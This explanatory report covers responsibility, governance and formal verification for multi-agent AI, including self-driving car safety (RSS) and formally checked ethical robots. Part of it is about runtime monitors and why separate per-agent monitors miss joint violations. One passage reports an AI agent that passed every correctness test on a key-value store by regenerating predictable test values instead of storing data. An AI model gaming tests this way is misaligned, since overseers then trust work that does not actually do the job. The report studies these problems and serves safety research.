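# Making multi-agent AI safe and ethical: responsibility, governance and verification combined

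## Why responsibility, governance and verification are considered together

A multi-agent system consists of two or more programs that each choose their own actions and whose actions affect one another. The programs may cooperate or compete. Examples include self-driving cars at a junction, robots in a warehouse and the pricing programs of rival shops. Companies now also run teams of programs that rely on large language models, in which one program might handle purchases and another payments.

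Three fields of research bear on how to keep multi-agent AI systems safe and ethical. Responsibility concerns who must bring about an outcome and who answers for it afterwards. Governance covers the rules for a system, the bodies that set them, and the means of applying and changing them. Verification uses mathematics to show that a system has a precisely stated property. The three are considered together because each depends on the others. A proof covers only the property that somebody wrote down, and a rule has no effect unless something applies it while the programs run. A person who answers for an outcome needs a rule to judge it by and a record of what happened.

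### Agents

An agent is a program that observes its surroundings, chooses actions and carries them out. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the Australian research body Gradient Institute, counts game-playing programs, voice assistants and self-driving cars as agents. In an LLM agent, a large language model (a neural network trained on text to predict the next word) makes the decisions. Software around the model turns its output into actions, such as a database query or an email, and feeds the results back. The same LLM agent can process invoices or write code, so it is more versatile than a chess program, but its behaviour is harder to predict.

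Companies end up with several such agents because departments automate their own work separately. That work overlaps, so an agent that processes new employees, for example, has to interact with one that sets up computer accounts and another that runs the payroll.

### Responsibility, accountability and liability

Responsibility can concern the future or the past. Someone responsible for a future outcome must bring it about, as when friends plan a picnic and Alice is responsible for transport and Bob for food. Responsibility for a past outcome falls on whoever others trace it to. After a crash between autonomous vehicles, investigators want to know who caused it, who knew how to avoid it and who, if anyone, arranged it, and these may be different parties. Both examples come from Yazdanpanah, Gerding and colleagues (2022), in *Reasoning About Responsibility in Autonomous Systems*. They separate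 responsibility from blame, so an agent that caused harm without knowing what its action would do is responsible but not blameworthy. Liability is narrower still. It is a legal duty to pay for or repair harm, and they tie it to breaking a rule that carries a penalty, such as a speed limit.

Accountability is a relation in which one party must explain its conduct to another, who can judge it and impose consequences. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review of 217 articles on non-governmental organisations that found 113 different conceptions of the term, but it draws from the literature a common core of three phases. First, the account-giver reports what it did. Next, the account-taker questions the report and the two debate it. Finally, the account-taker reaches a judgment and may require a remedy, such as a penalty, compensation or a changed procedure.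 Responsibility can exist without accountability. For example, a bus passenger who passes up the empty seat between two strangers may be causally responsible for their later marriage, but nobody will call on the passenger to explain it.

Yazdanpanah and colleagues want software to be able to calculate with these notions both before and after an event. Beforehand, the calculation can help make a team more reliable. If only one agent in a team of three is assigned to update a record and that agent fails, no other agent corrects the problem. Giving the task to two agents that coordinate wastes some effort but removes the single point of failure, so how a team shares responsibility is a measure of its resilience.

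After a group causes harm, it is difficult to determine which members are responsible. In an old legal puzzle that the paper adapts, one enemy poisons a traveller's water canteen, a second enemy empties it, and the traveller dies of thirst in the desert. If either enemy had not acted, the traveller would still have died. Under the usual test, a person is responsible only if the harm would not have happened without their act, so neither enemy is responsible, although together they plainly killed the traveller. Philosophers call this a responsibility void, and researchers have proposed several formal measures to fill it.

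The programme also includes verification. Yazdanpanah and colleagues argue that investigators should use formal methods to establish whether an agent broke a rule, and whether it could have avoided doing so, before ascribing responsibility. Their position paper makes the case for such tools but does not test any.

### Norms and their enforcement

A norm is an explicit rule about what an agent must, may or must not do. Designers can enforce a norm through regimentation or sanctioning. Regimentation makes the forbidden action impossible, as when payment software rejects every order above a set amount. Sanctioning leaves the action possible but detects and penalises it, as on railways without ticket barriers, where passengers can board without a ticket but a guard may fine them.

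Regimentation is often safer where it is available, but it reduces the agents' autonomy, as *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) points out. *Governing Governance* (2017) adds that a hard barrier is not always possible to build, and that it leaves no room for justified exceptions, such as a driver breaking the speed limit in an emergency.

A sanction such as a fine deters a program only if the program counts it as a cost when choosing actions. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024) addresses this by building norms and sanctions into the agents' deliberation. Because sanctions come after the act, they suit harms that somebody can still repair.

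### What verification establishes

Formal verification starts from two things. One is a model M, which describes the states a system can be in and the steps it can take from each. The other is a property φ, a precise statement, usually in logic, of what the system should do; another name for it is the specification. A run is one possible sequence of steps through M. The question is whether every run of M satisfies φ, which logicians write as

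M ⊨ φ

Many of the properties that matter here are safety properties, which require some bad condition to be false in every state of every run.

Model checking answers the question by searching the states that M can reach. If the program finds a run that breaks φ, it prints that run as a counterexample. In their Turing Award lecture, *Model Checking*, the method's founders Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009) stress how useful counterexamples are, and note that some engineers use model checkers only to find them. They also describe the main obstacle, which is that the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of agents. A system of n processes with m states each may have mⁿ joint states. Two agents with 1,000 states each can have a million joint states, and five can have a million billion.

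Deductive proof establishes the same kind of conclusion by arguing from axioms, and it can cover systems with infinitely many states. For decades people had to write these proofs by hand, and even a short program might need a long proof.

A runtime monitor is a program that checks actions against φ while the system operates. It can work without a complete model, but it checks only the current run, not every possible run. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) gives a monitor three possible verdicts: true, false and unknown. For the property "no error ever occurs", the verdict starts as unknown. It becomes false at the first error, or true if the monitor receives an event after which no error is possible. A monitor that receives only some of the events may never reach a verdict of true or false.

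Proof can also be combined with monitoring. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) describes a monitor for errors that arise when LLM agents in a team read and change the same data at once. Unlike most monitors in use, this one has a machine-checked proof that its code detects exactly the errors defined in its specification.

### An order split in two

Suppose a firm runs two purchasing agents, A and B, and each may place orders of up to 10,000 without a person's approval. A department needs equipment worth 18,000, and each agent orders half of it for 9,000. This could happen without anyone planning it if a third agent routinely divides large jobs into equal parts.

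Let *a* and *b* be the amounts that A and B have spent on one purchase without approval. The rules as written are *a* ≤ 10,000 and *b* ≤ 10,000, and a model checker will confirm, correctly, that every run satisfies both. But the firm set the limits because it wanted a person to look at any purchase above 10,000, and that is a different property:

*a* + *b* ≤ 10,000

Given this joint rule, the model checker finds a two-step counterexample, one order of 9,000 and then another. Without the rule, it would find no violation even with more computing power, because both properties it checks are true.

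Once the rule is written, enforcing it requires a monitor that receives both orders. Separate monitors on A and B would each see an order for 9,000 and let it pass. A monitor that receives both orders can add them up. It could then block the second order until a person approves it (regimentation), or let it through, alert the finance department and cut the agents' future limits (sanctioning).

Someone also has to be responsible for writing the joint rule. This takes some judgment, because they have to decide whether orders count as one purchase when they share a supplier, a week or a department. If that was nobody's job, an inquiry afterwards will find that A and B each kept to their own limit and that either order alone would have been unobjectionable. Nobody can be assigned backward-looking responsibility for the outcome, because nobody was given forward-looking responsibility for the rule.

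The firm could instead divide the joint rule between the agents. If each may spend at most 5,000 on any one purchase, the two limits imply *a* + *b* ≤ 10,000, so checking A and B separately is enough. But a person must then approve an ordinary order of 6,000. The limits also no longer guarantee the joint rule if someone installs a third purchasing agent, so somebody has to be responsible for that decision too.

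### Safe parts and unsafe wholes

The example illustrates why safe agents do not guarantee a safe collection of agents, a warning central to Reid and colleagues' guide. Spera (2026) proves this in *Safety is Non-Compositional* using about the simplest case possible. One agent has capability *u₁*, another has capability *u₂*, and having both makes a forbidden capability *f* available. The two agents can therefore reach *f* together, although neither can reach it alone.

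*When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) gives a practical example involving the add-on "skills" that users install in an LLM agent. One skill can only read files and another can only contact the network. Together they could leak private files, so a security rule forbids having both abilities. The same rule passes each skill when it is checked separately but flags the pair. In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) prove a similar result for agents that run programs and exchange messages. They conclude that if two agents each carry out a harmless piece of a dangerous computation, a monitor on only one of them lacks the information to detect the danger, however sophisticated it is.

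Researchers already knew of this kind of problem in software. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) traces it to earlier studies of "feature interaction", in which components that work on their own misbehave in combination, and Spera notes that security researchers have studied how privileges combine for decades. The proofs don't show how often harm results. In 900 records of multi-step tasks from public benchmarks, Spera found that 42.6% contained a step that needed several capabilities at once. This figure counts all joint dependencies, and most are presumably harmless, such as needing both a price and a visa check before booking a flight.

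It is still sometimes possible to reason from the parts to the whole, as with the limit of 5,000 for each agent. The proofs show only that such reasoning needs a condition on how the parts combine, and somebody has to work out that condition by looking at the whole.

### The requirement gap and the model gap

Even if the firm has written its joint rule and proved that the system obeys it, two things can still go wrong. The specification may not match what people want, which *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) calls the requirement gap. The model used for checking may also not match the world in which the system runs, which the paper calls the model gap.

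Their main example has both a requirement gap and a model gap. An AI agent had to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that keeps each value under a name. The agent's version ran about six times faster and passed every correctness test. It did so by regenerating the values on demand instead of storing them, which was possible because the test values followed a predictable pattern. The requirement gap was that nobody had written down that a store must keep what its users put into it. The model gap was that the tests used predictable values, while real users would supply arbitrary ones.

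In the purchasing example, the missing joint rule is a requirement gap. Even after the firm adds that rule, a model gap could remain. Suppose the model assumes that each order appears in the firm's ledger before the next check. In the real system, A and B might send their orders at the same moment, so that each is checked against a total of zero and both pass. The proof would still be valid, but it would apply to a ledger that works differently from the firm's.

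A proof cannot close either gap because it concerns only the relation between M and φ. Krentsel and colleagues allow for exceptions where both the wish and the world are small enough to write out in full, such as the requirement that an 8-bit adder return the right sum. For open and changing systems, they think nobody can certify that the gaps are closed, partly because people find out what they want by watching a system work. For example, a manager may see the need for human approval only after an agent has processed its first four-figure refund. They propose continually revising the specification and the model based on what happens in use, with accountable people keeping authority over the decisions that matter most.

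### For and against using several agents

Despite the trouble that interaction causes, a firm has three main reasons to use several agents instead of one. First, each agent can have a narrow role, which limits the damage it can do. For example, the agent that drafts orders can have no access to the bank account. Second, the agents can check one another. Third, the firm can record and monitor the messages between agents much more easily than the steps inside a single model's computation.

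The second argument is statistical. In a footnote to a guide mostly about dangers, Reid and colleagues concede that agents can correct individual errors by voting or averaging their answers. If three agents each err independently one time in ten, a majority of them will err less than three times in a hundred.

Voting relies on agents making errors independently, and two of the six failure modes that Reid and colleagues describe undermine that independence. Agents built on similar models tend to fail on the same inputs, and agents in discussion tend to reinforce one another's mistakes. If all three voters misread a chart in the same way, the vote will not catch the error. Similarly, Krentsel and colleagues point out that agents reviewing code share blind spots when they all work from the same incomplete documents. The other four failure modes are errors that cascade from agent to agent, garbled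 communication, false assumptions about what other agents know or will do, and conflicting goals.

A cascade can start from a small error. In an example from the guide, a forecasting agent at a manufacturer reads "10.5K units" on a bar chart as "105K units". The purchasing agent accepts the figure, calculates the materials for 105,000 units and pays extra for rush delivery. A person would probably have questioned a tenfold jump, but the agents downstream take the number as given. Narrow roles make this worse because the purchasing agent never sees the chart.

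The case for using several agents is strongest when the checkers run on a different model from the agents they check or receive different information, and when something monitors the whole exchange. Both conditions are easier to meet when one organisation controls every agent, the situation Reid and colleagues assume. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, the institute's later study for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), covers agents that work across organisational boundaries, where there may be no single owner to write the joint rule.

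## Self-driving cars: a definition of blame that permits a safety proof

A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway has traffic on all sides. If a neighbouring driver swerves into it, the car may have nowhere to go, however good its software is. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driving-technology company Mobileye therefore looked for a proof that a self-driving car will never cause a crash, rather than a proof that it will never be in one. For that they needed a mathematical definition of who causes a crash, which they named Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS).

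They wanted a proof because road testing takes too long. By their figures, human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours, and the public would expect machines to be a thousand times safer. Demonstrating a rate of one fatal accident per billion hours would take around 30 billion miles of driving, and the test would have to start again after any change to the planning software. Simulation doesn't avoid the problem, because a new driving policy may do something odd that confuses human drivers in a way the simulator doesn't model.

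### Turning the duty of care into a distance

The idea of blame in RSS comes from the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Drivers meet this duty partly by making reasonable assumptions, such as that the car ahead may brake hard but will not stop instantly. RSS expresses five rules of thumb mathematically: do not hit the car in front, do not cut in recklessly, do not take right of way that others have not given, be careful where visibility is poor, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

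The simplest case is one car following another in a single lane, for which RSS defines four terms:

- The safe distance is the smallest gap at which the rear car can still stop in time if the front car brakes as hard as the model allows.
- A situation is dangerous when the gap is smaller than the safe distance.
- The proper response is what each car must do once the situation becomes dangerous. The rear car has a short response time in which it may do anything except accelerate beyond a set limit. It must then brake at no less than a set rate until the gap is safe again. The front car must not brake harder than a limit of its own.
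- A car is responsible for a crash if it did not make the proper response.

The formula for the safe distance is

*d* = max(0, *v*ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v* + *a*ρ)²/(2*b*) − *u*²/(2*B*))

where

- *d* is the distance from the front of the rear car to the back of the front car;
- *v* is the speed of the rear car and *u* the speed of the front car;
- ρ (rho) is the rear car's response time;
- *a* is the greatest acceleration the rear car may use during the response time;
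- *b* is the lowest rate at which the rear car will brake after that;
- *B* is the highest rate at which the front car will brake.

The terms with a plus sign add up to the distance the rear car travels before it stops, and the last term is the distance the front car travels. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, points out that the formula turns "no collision will happen", a claim about the future, into a condition on present speeds and positions, which a computer in the car can check at any moment.

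Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The rear car has a response time of 1 s, during which it accelerates at no more than 2 m/s², and it then brakes at no less than 4 m/s². The front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s². In the worst case, the rear car covers 21 m and reaches 22 m/s during the response time, then needs 22²/8 = 60.5 m to stop, for a total of 81.5 m. The front car stops in 20²/16 = 25 m. The safe distance is the difference, 56.5 m.

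Now suppose the road is wet and the rear car can brake at only 3 m/s². Its braking distance grows to 80.7 m and the safe distance to about 76.7 m. If the software's braking setting is still 4 m/s² rather than 3, it will classify a gap of 56.5 m as safe. If the front car then brakes at 8 m/s², the rear car will hit it at 11 m/s, or about 40 km/h. This error is a model gap, because the formula and proof are correct but the calculation assumes the rear car can brake harder than it actually can.

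Cautious settings also have a drawback. If the rear car had to allow for the front car stopping instantly, the last term would vanish and the safe distance would be 81.5 m even on a dry road. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this requirement because traffic could not flow normally. A faster response shortens the dry-road distance considerably, to about 34 m with the 0.3 s that Hasuo gives as a sample value.

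The settings also determine who is to blame. Suppose *B* is 8 m/s², and a driver who brakes at 9 m/s² to avoid hitting a child is hit from behind by a car that had kept the safe distance. Under RSS, the driver in front is responsible because they braked harder than the car behind had to expect. Many people would find this strange. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values, because the values together specify what road users may assume about one another.

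### The theorem and its assumptions

The theorem is that if every road user makes the proper response at all times, no two will collide. For cars in lanes, the argument is as follows.

1. Take the worst case. The rear car accelerates at the limit for the whole response time and then brakes as gently as the rules permit, while the front car brakes at its maximum throughout. Any other permitted behaviour leaves more room.
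2. In this case the gap is smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped. The rear car brakes more gently than the front car, so once their speeds are equal the front car is the slower one until the end, and the gap keeps shrinking. The formula makes the gap positive at the start and at the end, so it is positive in between.
3. Extend this to the whole journey by induction. A safe gap has to become unsafe before there can be a crash. At that moment the rear car begins its proper response, and it will either regain a safe gap or stop without touching the car in front. Once stopped, it may not set off again until the gap is safe, and from there the argument repeats.
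4. Add sideways movement. Two cars can collide only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways. Cars driving side by side are already too close lengthwise, so if they drift together their duty is to stop drifting. Cars driving in line are already too close sideways, so the duty is to brake.
5. Add more cars. Each neighbour places an upper limit on a car's acceleration, and a car that obeys the lowest limit obeys them all.

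The last step works only because RSS defines duties between pairs of cars so that none conflicts with a duty to a third car. If RSS also required a car to speed up when another car approached fast from behind, a car between two others might have to accelerate and brake at the same time. Spera's proof that safe agents can form an unsafe whole does not contradict the theorem, because RSS includes this condition on how the agents combine.

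Real traffic includes drivers who ignore these rules, so RSS can guarantee only that a car that always makes the proper response is never responsible for a crash. This guarantee is true by definition, so its value depends on whether the definition matches what people mean by responsibility.

Crisafulli, Taha and Wolff list the theorem's assumptions in *Modeling and Analysing Cyber-Physical Systems in HOL-CSP*: sensors are perfect; a car's actual acceleration is exactly what its software chose, with no ice or other outside force; no car mistakes a pedestrian for another car; and everyone follows the same strategy and stays in lane. Mobileye's researchers treat sensor errors separately and statistically, by having at least two independent subsystems detect each object, so the safety claim for a whole car combines a proof with a failure rate.

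*Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]*, a post on an AI safety forum, describes an arrangement in which a much simpler program restricts what the neural network driving the car can make it do, so the developer does not have to prove anything about the network. This is regimentation, because the program blocks any action that breaks the RSS rules before it reaches the brakes or the steering. The arrangement protects against bad decisions, but if the sensors miss a car, the simple program will miss it too.

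### What later checks found

When Crisafulli and colleagues rebuilt the original handwritten proof in Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a proof, they found that some steps were wrong. One wrong step was the claim that if both cars brake during a short interval, and the front car is ahead at the beginning and at the end, they cannot have collided in between. In fact, the curves of their positions can cross and then cross back within the interval.

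The theorem was still true. Crisafulli and colleagues proved it by showing that the gap always stays larger than the difference between the two cars' braking distances, which is 25 m for the pair at 20 m/s. The proof took 700 lines, and about a hundred more extended it to any number of cars in a line. The proof for sideways movement needed 64 separate cases, though they say the original paper had presented it as a straightforward extension. The work also produced a shorter safe distance. The original formula assumes that the rear car accelerates at the limit during its response time, but the car's own software has access to the actual acceleration. If the car is holding its speed, 45 m is enough in the dry-road example instead of 56.5 m.

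In the original RSS model, each car knows the position and speed of the others instantly, and only its reaction takes time. In *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark*, Roohi, Kaur and colleagues (2018) allowed the observations to arrive late as well. Two cars that collide may then disagree about when the situation became dangerous, and it is not obvious that such a moment always exists. Under RSS, blame depends on what each car did after that moment, so without one, nobody may be responsible for a crash. They posed this as an open problem. They also argued, informally, that cars which apply the original formula to late data will sometimes crash. None of the automatic verification tools they surveyed could express these questions.

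Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues themselves describe a crash with no clear culprit. A yellow car follows a red car at a safe distance. The red car is heading for a stationary blue car, hidden from the yellow car, and swerves at the last moment. The yellow car hits the blue one. RSS allowed the yellow car to assume that the red car was keeping a proper distance from whatever was in front of it, so the yellow car is not responsible. The red car broke the rules but was not in the collision.

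They could have made the yellow car responsible by requiring it to allow for a hidden stationary car. At 30 m/s, with braking at 10 m/s², it would then have to stay at least 45 m behind the red car, and they note that motorway drivers often keep much less distance. The theorem still holds, because there would have been no crash if the red car had also followed the rules. But an investigator who applies the definition only to the two cars that collided will find nobody responsible, as with the poisoned and emptied canteen in the previous section.

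Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, translated some of the five rules into deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. They left out the rules on visibility and on avoiding crashes, which they found too vague to formalise. The obvious translation of the right-of-way rule obliges each car either not to proceed or to have been given way by all the others. But if a car skids on a wet road and cannot help proceeding, its only remaining obligation is to make all the other drivers give way, which it cannot do. The rule must also require that somebody be given right of way, because otherwise all the cars could wait forever.

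Shea-Blymyer and Abbas object mainly to the pairwise duties that the proof depends on. A driver who keeps braking for no reason may cause the car behind to brake repeatedly too, until a third car runs into the second. RSS has the first driver consider only collisions with their own car. In the logic they use, this amounts to permission to help cause accidents between others. If all three drivers followed RSS, the third would have kept a safe distance and there would be no crash. The objection matters on roads where some drivers don't follow RSS, which are the roads Mobileye wanted a definition of blame for.

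### Standards and law

Hasuo sees RSS as an answer to a commercial problem, which is that manufacturers do not know how far their liability for automated driving extends. Under RSS, a company could show that its car had followed the rules and was not responsible. Standards bodies and legislators have since dealt with parts of the problem, but the standard and the two laws described here do not adopt the RSS definition of blame.

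The standard is IEEE 2846, from the engineers' professional body IEEE. Jack Weast of Intel, then Mobileye's parent company, chaired the working group until 2022, when Francesca Favaro of the robotaxi company Waymo became acting chair (IEEE, 2022). The standard sets out a minimum list of reasonable assumptions and foreseeable scenarios that developers must consider when they build safety models for automated driving (IEEE, 2022). One such assumption is how hard the car ahead might brake. A companion document gives methods for choosing values to suit the situation, updating them as it changes and checking the choice, according to IEEE. The assumptions concern other road users, so the rear car's own braking rate, which was wrong in the wet-road example, is still left to its developer.

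The standard is still active, and IEEE (2026) reported that an amendment came out in May 2026. The working group planned a workshop for that July to take proposals for new projects. In describing the amendment, IEEE warns that compliance "does not guarantee the safety of the overall system".

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires every authorised self-driving vehicle to have a company, the "authorised self-driving entity", that is answerable for how it drives. Regulators can fine the company, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. A person in the driver's seat generally cannot be prosecuted for how the vehicle drives itself. The vehicles must be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce future risk, not to assign blame. Under a separate Act of 2018, the insurer compensates the victims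 of an accident caused by a vehicle that was driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

Most of the 2024 Act depends on further regulations. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to bring the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027, with pilots of driverless passenger services from spring 2026.

Police in California used to have no way to ticket a car without a driver. Since 1 July 2026, an officer who sees an apparent traffic violation by such a car has been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to its manufacturer, under rules set out in *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The manufacturer must then report the notice to the DMV, according to Fox LA's *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'*. This simple form of accountability depends on an officer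 seeing the violation, but it doesn't require a crash or a theory of what caused one.

### Blameless and safe

Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in the safety of automated vehicles, argues in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* that blame is the wrong measure of safety. He is criticising the industry's public claims and does not discuss RSS. When somebody dies in a crash, deciding which driver was at fault does not undo the death. If another driver runs a red light and hits a self-driving car, the other driver is to blame, but the self-driving car's makers should still count the crash as a failure if their car had detected the danger and had time to stop. Koopman compares such a crash to an unforced error in sport and would judge cars by how many such errors they make.

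RSS partly answers this with its rule about avoidable crashes. If another car fails to make the proper response, and a manoeuvre could prevent the collision without breaking any duty to other cars, the proper response includes that manoeuvre. Under RSS, a car that could have stopped for the red-light runner but did not would therefore share responsibility, so Koopman and Mobileye agree on this example.

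They differ on what a car should do before anything has gone wrong. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider a pedestrian standing at a crossing with a red pedestrian light. The car may assume that the pedestrian will stay on the pavement, so it may drive at normal speed. If the pedestrian steps out when the car is too close to stop, the car is not responsible. Similarly, RSS lets an approaching car assume that a child hidden behind a parked car will not run out. But a careful driver who sees a row of parked cars outside a school slows down. Koopman lists failing to drive more conservatively near schools and playgrounds among the patterns that would make automated cars unacceptable even if total deaths fell.

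In January 2026 a Waymo robotaxi struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at a higher speed. Federal regulators opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough, including in its speed before the child appeared, for a street outside a school at drop-off time. Under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), whether the car was cautious enough depends on which assumptions about hidden pedestrians somebody has declared reasonable.

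Two recalls show that regulators already treat some conduct as unsafe without first establishing that it caused a collision. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its robotaxi software because cars had driven past stopped school buses, and Koopman's essay mentions another recall over robotaxis that drove into flood water. The RSS theorem concerns collisions, not traffic law, so a car can keep every distance that RSS requires and still pass a school bus illegally. Waymo uses its own safety methods, so neither these events nor the company's overall crash record is evidence for or against the theorem.

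Defenders of RSS reply that no standard can require more than responsible conduct. The forum post's author argues that people call a driver safe for driving defensively, even though another car could hit that driver, so safety among many agents has to mean not causing harm. In the discussion under the post, the machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich answered that nobody can prove safety in an open world. Cars encounter toddlers, deer and new kinds of scooter, and no perception system can be guaranteed to recognise something it has never encountered. The post's author accepted this as a general claim but maintained that the narrower aim, a car that does not cause accidents, was still achievable.

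The narrower aim also depends on perception, since a car that fails to recognise a toddler cannot respond properly to one. Dietterich suggested calling the field "provable safety modulo assumptions" and measuring its progress by how far engineers can reduce the assumptions. The author liked the idea and changed the title of the post.

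## Robots whose ethical choices are formally checked

A car can avoid causing a crash by following the RSS rules, but those rules do not rank one harm against another. An aircraft making an emergency landing may need such a ranking, because it may damage something wherever it lands. Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher, computer scientists at the University of Manchester, design machines that make such choices using an explicit policy, then use a model checker to prove that the machines follow it.

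In these designs, ordinary control software flies the aircraft or moves the robot, and a separate program makes the decisions. This program, called a rational agent or BDI agent (for "beliefs, desires and intentions"), stores beliefs about its surroundings, goals, and plans for reaching them. Because the beliefs, goals and plans are explicit, an investigator can find out why the agent acted as well as what it did. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a speeding car. Its agent may have had a wrong belief about the speed limit, or it may have judged that speeding was the only way to avoid an accident, and a regulator may need to know which.

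### An emergency landing

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, developed the method, and Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe how it worked for an unmanned aircraft. The aircraft's ethical policy is a set of principles in order of gravity. Starting with the worst to break, they are: do not harm people, do not harm animals, do not damage the aircraft itself, and do not damage property. The agent prefers the plan that breaks the fewest principles, both in number and in gravity. It has up to four plans:

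- land in an empty field, which breaks no principle;
- land on an empty public road, which risks damage to property;
- land in a field with overhead power lines, which also risks damage to property;
- land in a field with people in it, which risks harming them.

Suppose the agent believes that no empty field is within reach but that the other three plans are available. It rules out the field with people because that plan breaks the most serious principle. The policy ranks the road and the power lines equally, so the agent may choose either. If it later believes that an empty field is within reach, it must choose the empty field.

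The property to be checked amounts to this, for any two plans *p* and *q*:

available(*p*) ∧ available(*q*) ∧ *p* ≺ *q* → ¬choose(*q*)

Here "available" means that the agent believes it can carry out the plan, and *p* ≺ *q* means that *p* breaks the policy less seriously than *q*. In words, the agent never picks a worse plan when a better one is available. The model checker tried every combination of available plans, which gives 15 cases when at least one of the four is available. It confirmed, for example, that the aircraft lands on a road only when no empty field is available.

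The checker ran on the agent's actual program, not on a separate description of it. Fisher and colleagues explain that this makes the check slower but removes the worry that the description and the program differ. The agent's surroundings are still a model, because the checker gives the agent its beliefs directly, without a camera.

The proof doesn't show that the agent's beliefs are true, that its plans will work, or that its ranking is morally right. If the camera misses some hikers in long grass, the agent will land on them, and the proven property will still hold. A crosswind could carry the aircraft off the road and into a house. This policy treats any harm to an animal as worse than any damage to property, so the aircraft would hit the power lines that supply a hospital rather than injure one sheep.

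Dennis and Fisher leave responsibility for the ranking with people. Their agents apply criteria of right and wrong but cannot choose them, so the developer or deployer has to ensure that the reasoning is ethical.

### A robot, an aircraft and a house that would not evacuate

*Specifying Agent Ethics* compares the aircraft with two other systems and finds two kinds of properties worth checking. The first kind shows that the program applies its ethical theory correctly, and the second shows that the theory leads to the right action in a particular situation.

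The robot, an example of the first kind, works near a person in a room that contains hazards. If the person heads towards one, the robot's planner suggests places where the robot could step in the way, and a separate "governor" program ranks the suggestions. The ranking follows Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which put protecting humans first, obeying them second and self-protection third. Dennis and Fisher know the laws are flawed and used them only as a test. For each law and each pair of suggestions, the checker tried all three possibilities: the first is better, the second is better, or they are equal. This showed that the governor picks a suggestion that breaks the third law only if every alternative breaks the first or second. A governor that faithfully applied terrible laws would pass the same kind of check.

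For the aircraft, the team decided beforehand where it should land in each situation, then checked that the policy chose those sites. A smart home failed a similar check, which required it to always evacuate its occupants in a fire, by day or night.

The smart home followed the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology about actions with both good and bad consequences. One of its conditions is that a bad consequence must not be the means to a good one. The designers valued people's safety at +10 and having the lights on at −1, because lights use electricity. At night, people need the lights on to see their way out. Evacuating them has a total value of +9, but the principle forbade it because the small harm of having the lights on is a means to the rescue.

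The program had applied the principle correctly, so a proof of the first kind would not have revealed the problem. Dennis and Fisher use the example to argue that a system is not necessarily correct just because the people affected have approved its values. Each line of the model looks sensible, and they think many people would have approved it. The researchers could not agree on a repair at first, but they now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a further result of the lights being on, which removes the harm from the chain that leads to the rescue. This would work, but whether the house evacuates would then depend on where a programmer places the use of electricity in the model.

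### People and drones in one model

*Engineering Responsible And Explainable Models In Human-Agent Collectives* (2023) applies model checking to a whole group, including the people. In its scenario, two teams search for casualties after a disaster. The first has two drones, a planning program, two "bronze" commanders who watch the video and can fly the drones by hand, and a "silver" commander who sets the tasks. The second has one drone, one planning program, one bronze commander and one silver commander. The paper models these ten members and their shared environment as 11 agents in MCMAS, a model checker for multi-agent systems.

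The study aims to cover safety, control, ethics and trust together. A typical safety property is that drones stay on the ground in dangerous weather. The control properties specify who may overrule whom. For example, a bronze commander can take over a drone unless the drone is avoiding a collision or low on battery. No formulae are specific to trust, which is supposed to come from explanations. The engineer gets these by reading counterexamples and stepping through simulations.

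The ethical properties concern dilemmas, such as what a drone should do when it loses contact with its base. Each action has one consequence, and each consequence has a whole-number score for how good or bad it is. Under the study's utilitarian principle, a drone may take only an action with the highest score. Under its do-no-harm principle, a drone may take only actions with scores of zero or more. In one dilemma, a drone with a failing battery can either crash into a full football stadium or climb and hit a small passenger aircraft. If both outcomes have negative scores, the do-no-harm principle permits neither action, even though the drone will still come down.

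MCMAS checked 31 formulae on a model with about 7 × 10³⁸ reachable states in 9.5 seconds. One formula concerned a failing drone that could crash into either a public car park or the team's own hangar, which held critical equipment. The formula required the silver commander to authorise a crash into the hangar, but MCMAS found a counterexample in which the commander refused.

The result shows that a checker can handle a model of this size, which was not obvious given how quickly the number of states grows. It is weaker evidence about ethics, because the example ethical formulae check that the model goes from a set of scores to the matching list of permitted actions. This makes them closer to the robot's property than to the aircraft's. An engineer chooses the scores, guided by codes of conduct, and judges by eye whether the model has resolved a dilemma properly. In the model, every agent also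 observes every action instantly. One formula requires the silver commander to stop the other drone in the next step after the first loses contact, but a real commander would have to notice the loss first. The study did not test the method with real drones or their operators.

### Different evidence for different layers

No single method can provide the evidence a regulator would need for a whole aircraft or robot. Fisher and colleagues therefore divide an autonomous system into three layers and ask which methods suit each.

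| Layer | What it does | Example in aviation | Suitable evidence |
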